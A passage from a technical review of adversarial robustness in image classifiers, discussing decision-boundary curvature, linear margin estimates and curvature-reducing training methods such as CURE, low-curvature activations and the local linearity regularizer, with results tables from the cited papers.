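| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

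The averages are within 10% of the prediction, but individual images vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for MNIST at m = d/100. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of calculating κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The slices looked flat except where the boundaries with two different classes met.

The good fit shows that the boundary's average curvature is low, but not that the theorem's condition holds, because a few sharply curved directions would hardly affect the fit. Suppose the boundary bends towards the image in only one direction, with a radius equal to the margin. A smaller radius is impossible, because another boundary point would then be nearer. The curvature is then about 500 times the theorem's limit at m = d/100. But the attacker's path in a random subspace has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, so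 the bend brings the boundary closer by about r/(2m). On CIFAR-10, where m is about 31, that is less than 2% of the margin.

### Curvature near natural images

Measuring each direction separately does reveal such curvature. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed all the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images. Most were approximately zero, and a small number were clearly positive or negative.

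The profile leaned towards negative curvature, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image more than towards it. This could be why the ratios in the table above are slightly larger than 1, although an imperfect search within the subspace would have the same effect. The 2017 preprint by Fawzi and colleagues uses the asymmetry to detect adversarial examples. An image that has just crossed the boundary sees the same surface from the other side, so the average curvature changes sign. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, this test identified more than 95% of images correctly with the best threshold, but it became less accurate as the perturbations grew. (One table in the preprint has the signs reversed, but the text and the detection algorithm agree with the reading given here.)

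The decision boundary curves in largely the same directions from one image to the next. Using 100 training images, Fawzi and colleagues found 200 directions in which the boundary tends to bend, out of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Projecting an adversarial perturbation onto these directions preserved, on average, 64% of its length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images. The networks were also much more sensitive to noise within this subspace than outside it. So the boundary is flat in most directions, but adversarial perturbations have a large component in the few directions where it bends.

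### Networks with random weights

Some networks are provably close to linear before any training. One example is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random weights and a single output whose sign gives the class. If the input has dimension d and length √d, and the weights are scaled so that each hidden unit receives a value of about 1, then the output and its gradient both have a typical size of about 1. The linear margin estimate is therefore also about 1, which is 1/√d of the input's length, or about 2% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. In a wide network, a step this short changes each hidden unit's input only slightly, so few units switch on or off and the gradient stays almost the same.

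*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step changes the class with high probability if the number of hidden units is less than exponential in the input dimension. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as the layers' widths are not too different. They attribute the adversarial examples to these networks computing functions very close to linear. Some limit on depth is necessary, because certain very deep random networks compute a nearly constant function.

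These theorems explain why a gradient step works so well on a network at the start of training. They do not cover trained weights, and training can add curvature.

### Training on a linearization

If a trained network is nearly linear around its inputs, we should be able to find its sensitive directions without a search. Johnson and Rim (2026) test this in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. For a given input vector z, applying a ReLU layer is the same as multiplying z by the matrix I − vvᵀ, where v is the unit vector along the negative part of z. Writing every layer this way and multiplying out splits the network into a fixed linear map (plus a constant) and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with L layers, the correction has rank at most L − 1, so it responds to at most L − 1 input directions.

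Johnson and Rim compute vectors that span these directions during an ordinary forward pass. They found seven such directions in an MNIST network, then attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing perturbations of up to 10% of the image's l2 norm. The attack succeeded on 28.0% of test images. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations reduced this to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

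The training method penalizes changes in the predicted class when the logits move along the corresponding output vectors. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 steps of PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, with the attack budget as a fraction of the image's l2 norm.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Low-rank expansion | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
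|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The method matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.020. This is weak evidence for the linearization, because the ordinarily trained network is almost as accurate at these budgets. At 0.012, the accuracies of all four networks differ by at most ten test images.

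The larger budgets are more informative. Johnson and Rim attribute the method's shortfall at these budgets to perturbations leaving the region where the expansion describes the network. However, between 0.050 and 0.150 the method keeps a fairly steady share of the improvement from 40-step training, about three-quarters, so the linearization seems to identify most of the important directions even at these distances. All the results are for MNIST, and Johnson and Rim say the comparison needs repeating with more random seeds.

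### The few directions that bend

The main objection to the linear view is that a boundary can be flat in nearly every direction and still bend in the ones that matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argue this in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, using single small changes that fool a network on most images.

A flat boundary can explain universal perturbations only if the directions from images to their nearest boundary points lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. For a linear classifier they do, because that subspace has one dimension fewer than the number of classes. For deep networks the subspace is usually larger, and a flat boundary then explains only universal perturbations much longer than those researchers find. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that short universal perturbations must exist if the boundary bends towards most images in a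 shared set of directions.

They tested this on LeNet with CIFAR-10, using 100 training images to find the directions in which, on average, the boundary bends most strongly towards the image. Random perturbations drawn from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. Perturbations drawn from the flat model's subspace did not reach this rate.

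This is strong evidence that curvature matters for universal perturbations, but it is less direct evidence about the margin. By the √d law, a fifth of the random-noise distance on CIFAR-10 is roughly eleven times the margin, so these perturbations go far beyond the nearest boundary crossing.

Bending becomes a problem for the linear estimate when the gradient at the image does not point at the nearest boundary point. Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient is off by 40°. If the boundary is flat, a ray from the image along the gradient reaches it at a distance of 1.31. If the boundary is a parabola that bends towards the image with a curvature of 1, the distance is 1.02. If it bends away with the same curvature, the ray never reaches it. In the 2018 profiles, bending away is more common than bending towards the image, so a small number of curved directions could put the ray distance far from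 the margin. How often this happens depends on the gradient's angular error, which the profiles do not measure.

The linear estimate can be inaccurate even if the boundary is perfectly flat, because rescaling the score can change the estimate without moving the boundary. The ratios in the random-subspace experiment compare two distances to the boundary, so they cannot validate the estimate. Validating it requires comparing it directly with the true distance or measuring how the gradient changes on the way to the boundary.

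## The view that surfaces curve sharply and should be flattened

Other researchers have measured large changes in the loss gradient around an image. They argue that this curvature makes networks easier to fool and that training should reduce it. If they are right, flattening the surface could make the network more robust and the linear margin estimate more accurate.

This view is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since the two claims concern different properties. A linear score with a steep slope reaches the boundary within a short distance, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. A score whose slope starts gentle but steepens on the way also reaches the boundary within a short distance, because of its curvature. For a given score difference, the margin is large only if the slope is gentle and stays gentle.

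### Loss curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then fine-tuned both networks on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Fine-tuning an existing network separates the effect of the adversarial examples from that of other differences between two training runs.

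They computed the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian at 100 random test images. Images in both datasets have 3,072 pixel values, so the Hessian at each image has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature in one of the perpendicular directions. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were much smaller on both datasets.

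Softmax alone could explain why so few eigenvalues are large. With ten classes, the loss Hessian given in the introduction has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues within one linear region of a ReLU network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite step apart, so their eigenvalues also reflect the network's changes in slope between regions, but the profile does not separate this effect from that of softmax.

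The curvature is strongest close to the gradient direction, which matters most for a linear estimate. The gradient's alignment with the direction of strongest curvature is 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. For two classes, the loss and the score difference have the same gradient direction, so the linear estimate extrapolates in a direction where the slope of the loss changes quickly.

The original CIFAR-10 network had much higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD, and this gap nearly closed after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this view. Accuracy under DeepFool lay between the two, at 11.0% before fine-tuning and 57.5% after it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust, yet a simple attack works almost as well on it as a complex one. If the gradient hardly changes within the perturbation budget, an attack gains little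 by recomputing it.

### Curvature of the boundary itself

Loss curvature can fall without changing the decision boundary. For the two-class linear classifier in the introduction, multiplying both logits by 0.1 reduces the loss's second derivative at the boundary from 6.25 to 0.0625, but the boundary remains the same straight line. Whether adversarial training flattens the boundary is therefore a separate question from whether it reduces loss curvature.

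Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted random cross-sections of the decision regions. After fine-tuning, the boundaries were flatter and farther from the image, but the plots do not give a curvature figure. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates curvature from the predicted labels alone. The method starts with an image and a point on the boundary, and estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from how small random changes affect the label. That direction and the line from the image to the boundary point span a plane, and a search along a semicircle in this plane finds a second boundary point. Sun assumes that a circular arc joins the two points and searches for the arc's closest point to the image, which fixes the circle and its curvature. The formula measures the radius relative to the distance from the image to the first boundary point, so a curvature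 of 1 means that the radius equals that distance.

Sun reports averages of the logarithm of curvature. These must be natural logarithms because the analysis discards curvatures above 1,000. Converted back to curvature, the typical value for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.53 at boundary points between 1 and 2 units from the image. For seven robust networks with the same architecture, it was between 0.04 and 0.19. On ImageNet, at distances of 30 to 40, the typical curvature was about 26 for an ordinary network and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three adversarially trained ones.

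Ordinary and robust networks clearly differ in curvature, but the association Sun describes between curvature and the exact level of robustness is loose. Of the three CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness, the most robust has a slightly more curved boundary than the second most robust at distances of 1 to 2. The curvature measurements are also less certain, because the estimated direction perpendicular to the boundary was off by about 38° to 48°, and using more queries to estimate it lowered the measured curvature.

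The measured curvature depends even more on the choice of boundary. These figures are for targeted attacks, which look for the boundary with one chosen class, but the margin depends on the nearest boundary with any class. For the ordinary ImageNet network at distances of 30 to 40, the curvature was about 26 for the targeted boundary and 0.4 for the untargeted one. Most of the sharp curvature in Sun's ImageNet results is therefore in boundaries that a linear margin estimate would not use.

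Boundary curvature and loss curvature are both lower after adversarial training. Both are also concentrated in a few directions. For the boundary, the evidence is the 2018 profiles of Fawzi and colleagues, which were flat in most directions. How closely the two curvatures vary together is unknown, because neither Sun nor Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated both for the same networks.

### What the curved directions do

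Flattening a network might remove something it needs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested what networks use their curved directions for. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary, calculated the Hessian of the score difference there, and averaged it over the images. The eigenvectors of the average gave directions ranked from most curved to flattest.

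They then projected images onto some of these directions and discarded the rest. In many cases the network could classify the images almost as well as before using only a few of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations also lay mostly in the curved directions. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable in the same directions that they use for classification, so a defence that suppresses those directions must reduce accuracy.

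For example, they shrank ImageNet images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before classification. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the share of DeepFool perturbations that still fooled it fell from 100% to 41.65%. Making the same perturbations ten times longer reversed most of this apparent gain in robustness, raising the share to 88.30%. Attacks designed for the modified network were as effective as before.

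A flat surface can still carry information about the class, because the score can rise steadily along a direction without any curvature. However, Jetley and colleagues found that the score changes fastest in the most curved directions, and they recovered much the same directions from DeepFool perturbations, which use only gradients. A penalty on curvature is therefore likely to change the slope of the score too.

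### Deriving the CURE penalty

Adversarial training lowers curvature and improves robustness, but the lower curvature could be a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE (curvature regularization), which reduces curvature without training on adversarial examples.

The derivation starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the loss's input Hessian H. The penalty is the sum of their squares, so large positive and large negative eigenvalues both count heavily. Calculating every eigenvalue at each training step would be too expensive, but random vectors give the same sum. Let z be a vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its coordinates z₁, …, z_d along the eigenvectors of H have the same distribution, and

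‖Hz‖² = λ₁²z₁² + … + λ_d²z_d²

Each zᵢ² averages 1, so the average of ‖Hz‖² over random z is exactly the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

The vector Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along z. Two gradients approximate it:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

where ℓ is the loss and h is the step size. There is no need to form H itself, but every random vector requires another backward pass, and the average needs many of them.

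Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the random vectors with a single direction, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1. This is the direction of FGSM. The final penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

and training minimizes the loss plus γ times this penalty, where the weight γ absorbs the factor 1/h².

The single direction works because it is close to the direction of greatest curvature. For a unit vector z with an alignment of 0.43, the direction of greatest curvature contributes about 0.18 times the largest squared eigenvalue to ‖Hz‖². For a random unit vector, it contributes 1/3,072 times that squared eigenvalue on average, over 500 times less. The 0.43 is the alignment of the gradient, not its sign, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report nearly identical results with either. They also find that the sum of squared eigenvalues, estimated with 100 random vectors, falls during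 training even though the penalty uses only one direction.

### Why the step is finite

If h went to zero, the penalty on a ReLU network would measure only the curvature from the softmax, because the logits are piecewise linear. A finite h also captures the creases that an attack would cross, where the slope of the logits changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increase the step length h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then hold it there. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255, but on that scale a step of length 1.5 would change each pixel by less than 0.03. If the values run from 0 to 1, the step changes each pixel by about 7/255, close to the attack budget of 8/255 in their experiments. The 0-to-1 scale is more likely because it matches their stated purpose for h.

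The finite-step penalty compares the gradient at only two points, so it can be small even if the gradient changes between them and then changes back. It also does not limit curvature beyond the step, where the boundary may be.

### What CURE achieves and what it costs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with CURE for 20 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy on unperturbed test images, then under PGD. The l-infinity budget was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier publications.

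| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 36.3 | 79.4 / 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 41.4 | 87.3 / 45.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3 / 0.9 | 91.1 / 28.4 | 93 / 33 |

CURE achieves 83% to 90% of the adversarial accuracy of adversarial training and lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 14 points. On the WideResNet, 50% of the images that the CURE network classifies correctly are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 52% for adversarial training, so part of the gap in adversarial accuracy there comes from the difference in clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the shares are 45% and 55%.

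During fine-tuning, curvature fell as adversarial accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalue profile closely resembled that of the network fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that effects of higher order than curvature and a poor choice of γ and h could explain the remaining shortfall.

They present CURE as needing less computation than adversarial training. The penalty takes two backward passes and needs only 20 epochs from an existing network, whereas adversarial training usually takes about ten backward passes per update and starts from scratch. This advantage depends on the number of epochs and backward passes being compared. In later experiments by Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who trained every network for 200 epochs, CURE took about 500 seconds per epoch, the same as adversarial training with three steps of PGD. Ordinary training took about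 100 seconds.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. If the penalty had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, more steps or a gradient-free attack should have found many more errors. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, which estimates an attack direction from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. It found a clearly stronger perturbation than PGD for only a few images in a batch of 1,000.

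This is good evidence against severe masking, but the original figures were still somewhat too high. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and obtained 38.5% for CURE's WideResNet and 33.7% for its ResNet-18, which are 2.9 and 2.6 points lower than first reported. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared with their WideResNet fell by about 1.5 points, to 44.3%. CURE therefore trailed adversarial training by 5.8 points instead of 4.4, but it kept most of its improvement over ordinary training.

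### Activation functions with less curvature

A network's curvature comes partly from its activation functions, the nonlinear functions that its units apply. For a network with one hidden layer, weights W₁ and w₂, and activation σ, the input Hessian of the output is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Halving the second derivative of σ everywhere halves this Hessian if nothing else changes. Replacing the activation function costs almost nothing during training.

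In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with ten-step PGD and different activations. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was higher for activations with more curvature. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 for four smooth activations, in order of decreasing curvature, with ReLU for comparison. The last column is for the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images.

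| Activation | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| GeLU | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| Mish | 57.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| SiLU | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| ReLU | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |

Low-curvature activations greatly reduce overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy, but they do not improve the best test accuracy, which is highest for ReLU. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was well ahead of ReLU at the end of training (24.3% against 18.8%), but the two were almost equal when training stopped at the best point. Lower input curvature therefore did not make these networks more robust than a ReLU network stopped at the right time.

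Too little curvature can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the largest second derivative of the activation function up to 50. Although they ran each setting only once, accuracy under AutoAttack was consistently highest when this value was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training.

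The earlier results fit this range. Singla and colleagues also tested x·sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, this maximum rose from 0.25 to 5, and accuracy under PGD rose from 45.2% to 50.6%. SiLU is this function with β = 1, so its maximum is only 0.5.

Yu and colleagues explain the fall at low values by the network's limited ability to represent complicated functions. They explain the fall at high values in terms of the Hessian with respect to the weights, not the input. The result shows that continuing to flatten activation functions eventually hurts performance, but it does not establish that input curvature is good for robustness.

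### Low-curvature networks

A smaller Hessian does not always mean a more linear function. If we multiply the loss by 0.1, its Hessian shrinks tenfold, but so does its gradient, and the function is no closer to a straight line. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore use the normalized curvature

‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is the loss, the numerator is the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Hessian, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is close to the quantity that determines the error of the linear estimate. If f were the score difference, the normalized curvature times the linear estimate would be an upper limit on the size of km/a², the number in the correction factor.

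Because f is the loss, the match is imperfect. Multiplying the logits of the two-class linear classifier by 0.1, as above, reduces the normalized curvature of its loss at the input (1, 0.5) from 4.97 to 0.31, although the logits are linear in both cases. Srinivas and colleagues state in an appendix that the normalized curvature of the loss is always below that of the logits, but this example contradicts that, since the logits have no curvature. In their own decomposition of the loss Hessian, one term contains the Hessians of the logits, but the other contains only the logits' gradients and the curvature of the softmax step, so the loss can curve even when the logits are linear.

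To lower curvature cheaply, Srinivas and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the data. The normalized curvature of a layered network is at most a sum over its layers. Each layer contributes the curvature of its activation multiplied by its width and by the largest slopes of the layers up to it. They make three changes to the network:

- The activation is a shifted softplus, (1/β) log((1 + e^{βx})/2), with a trainable β for each layer. It approaches the straight line x/2 for small β and ReLU for large β.
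- The convolutional and fully connected layers have a largest slope of exactly 1.
- The batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers, have a trainable limit on their slope.

A penalty lowers the values of β and the logarithms of the batch normalization limits. It involves only these few parameters, so it needs no second backward pass.

The next table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. "Gradient penalty" is a penalty on the length of the loss gradient at the input. The last three columns show percentage accuracy under PGD with l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, then training time in seconds per epoch.

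| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 17.7 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 | 500 |
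| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 | 500 |

The low-curvature network has about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalized curvature and almost the same clean accuracy, but it took 1.6 times as long to train. Much of that extra time may be unnecessary. Limiting the slopes of the convolutional layers added the most training time but did not reduce curvature on its own. Changing only the activation reduced curvature to 57, and changing only batch normalization reduced it to 66.

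Srinivas and colleagues also found that the loss gradient and Hessian were more than ten times larger at test images than at training images, while the normalized curvature was nearly the same at both. CURE and similar penalties work at individual training images. Low loss curvature at those images does not guarantee equally low curvature at new ones, so the loss curvature needs to be measured on test images.

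### Flattening through the learning rate

Some training procedures lower curvature without adding a penalty to the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable in any direction where the loss's curvature with respect to the weights exceeds 2/η. A higher learning rate therefore steers training towards weights where this curvature is low. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that this also lowers curvature with respect to the input.

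According to their theorem, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over the randomness of training, is approximately no larger for networks trained with a higher learning rate than for those trained with a lower one. The theorem assumes that training is stable and close to convergence and that the loss is twice differentiable, which is not strictly true of ReLU networks. It also assumes that the signal entering each layer, relative to the size of the layer's weights and the signal's sensitivity to the input, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

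Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by searching for small perturbations that turn the input gradient as far as possible while changing the output little. On a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, their measure of the turn was 0.61 for the baseline and 0.10 after training with a high learning rate. If we ignore the measure's adjustment for changes in the output, these figures correspond to turns of about 35° and 6°, although the results varied widely between images. Training with a high learning rate took no longer than ordinary training, while a penalty on the input gradient gave a similar 0.11 but took about four times as long.

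A gradient that turns less makes the direction of a linear estimate more reliable. But Mehrpanah and colleagues study attributions, which are gradient-based explanations of a prediction, and these figures do not measure adversarial accuracy or the distance to the boundary. The higher learning rate also raised clean accuracy from 77% to 83%, so the baseline may simply have had a poor learning rate.

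### Does lower curvature cause the robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a "driving effect" behind the success of adversarial training, because the CURE penalty lowers curvature and improves robustness without adversarial examples. The experiment does not establish that lower curvature causes the improvement, because the penalty changes other things too.

The length of the gradient is the most important of these. CURE penalizes the difference between two gradients, and a network can reduce that difference by making both shorter. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, CURE reduced the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.9. A plain gradient penalty reduced it to the same value and gave almost the same adversarial accuracy, 61.1% against 61.3% for CURE at a budget of 0.1. Under a stronger attack, a targeted version of PGD that sets its step sizes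 automatically, the figures were 50.3% and 50.1%.

The low-curvature network provides the opposite test, since it reduces normalized curvature about fourfold without shortening the gradient. Its accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 39.7%, only about two points above the ordinary network's. If low curvature were enough for robustness, the improvement should have been much larger.

Curvature seems to matter once the gradient is short. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2, even though the gradient became slightly longer. We would expect this from a quadratic approximation of the loss, in which the slope term is proportional to the distance and the curvature term to the square of the distance.

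For the same reason, these experiments may understate how much curvature matters at larger distances. The largest l2 budget in the table is 0.2, while a perturbation that uses the full l-infinity budget of 8/255 in the original CURE experiments has an l2 length of about 1.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Combining CURE with the gradient penalty also gave 60.8% accuracy under the targeted attack, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than with ordinary training. So CURE may add something that a gradient penalty lacks, although the combination could also be a stronger penalty of the same kind.

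Theory does not settle the question either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation improve as curvature falls only if the gradient and the loss gap stay fixed, and CURE changes both. Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss can change near an input, which shows that a small gradient and low curvature together are sufficient to keep the loss nearly constant. They title this result "Low Curvature is Necessary for ℓ₂ Robustness", but it does not rule out other ways of being robust.

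Flattening may still make the linear margin estimate more accurate even where it adds little robustness. A steep score with little curvature has a small margin, but the linear estimate of that margin is accurate. If the score's curvature in the low-curvature networks fell as much as the loss's did, the limit on km/a² would be about four times lower for the same linear estimate. Srinivas and colleagues do not report the score's curvature or compare any estimate with a true distance, so their data cannot confirm this.

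## Training the loss to follow its linear approximation

CURE compares the loss gradient at only two points. Other penalties reduce the gap between the loss and its linear approximation throughout a neighbourhood of each training image. The main motive is to save compute, because adversarial training on a nearly linear loss does not need ten or thirty attack steps per update.

### The local linearity measure

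A first-order approximation predicts that a perturbation δ changes the loss by δ·∇ℓ(x). Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, write the error of this prediction as

g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

and define the local linearity measure γ(ε, x) as the largest value of g(δ) over all perturbations with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. It is zero only if the loss is exactly linear throughout the neighbourhood.

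The measure limits how much an attack can raise the loss. For every δ in the neighbourhood,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The proof takes two lines:

1. ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)], because the added terms cancel.
2. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket's absolute value is g(δ), which is at most γ(ε, x).

An attack therefore raises the loss only slightly if the slope term and γ are both small. But γ is computed on the loss, which is curved even for the linear classifier in the introduction. At the input (1, 0.5), the first-order prediction of the loss at the boundary is 0.04, while the true value is 0.69. So γ within an l2 distance of 1 is 0.65, even though the linear margin estimate from the logits is exact.

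### The LLR objective

Qin and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the local linearity regularizer (LLR):

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the first-order prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ* requires an inner search like PGD, but one that maximizes the error of the linear prediction instead of the loss. The networks use softplus instead of ReLU because the penalty assumes a smooth loss.

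A linear loss can be very steep, and then γ is zero but an attack still succeeds. For a general loss, the slope term is therefore necessary. Cross-entropy is an exception because its slope and its curvature are linked. Take two classes and a linear score difference, and let p be the probability of the wrong class. If a perturbation changes the score difference by Δ, the slope term is pΔ and the curvature term of the loss is p(1 − p)Δ²/2. Eliminating Δ gives

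(slope term)² = 2p/(1 − p) × curvature term

So a penalty that removes the curvature also removes the slope, unless the network is confident in the wrong class. For any number of classes, Qin and colleagues prove that

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ(ε, x) + e)/q)

where q is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the logits as linear. The proof does not limit e, so the argument is only as good as that approximation.

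In experiments, the linearity term alone was enough on CIFAR-10 but less so on ImageNet. Removing the slope term lowered adversarial accuracy under the strongest attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

### How the measure behaves under adversarial training

Qin and colleagues first measured γ in networks trained without a linearity penalty. They trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, with a budget of 8/255, and estimated γ on training images with a 50-step search. Networks trained with one or two attack steps had a γ of about 10, and those trained with four or more had a γ of about 0.1. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

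Accuracy under a strong attack rose just as abruptly, from 0% for the networks trained with one or two steps to 45.9% with four steps, 46.0% with eight and 46.1% with sixteen.

A network trained directly on the linearity term, with two steps in the inner search and no slope term, reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. Its γ values on test images were similar to those after 20-step adversarial training. With one step, accuracy was only 1.6%.

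But two-step adversarial training does not always fail. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) used it to reach 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. They suggest the difference comes from their learning-rate schedule and their use of ordinary signed steps instead of the Adam optimizer that Qin and colleagues used. At a budget of 16/255, two-step training did fail, averaging 9.9% over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points.

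### LLR against CURE and adversarial training

The next table gives the percentage accuracy Qin and colleagues report for a Wide-ResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 signed gradient steps. The strong attack, called Untargeted, follows the gap between logits for 200 steps and restarts 20 times. The very strong attack, Multi-Targeted, runs a separate search towards every other class. TRADES is a training method that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed version. The rows marked "published" are networks from earlier work, and Qin and colleagues trained the others with softplus units.

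| Training | No attack | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.8 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.3 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| LLR | 86.8 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.1 |

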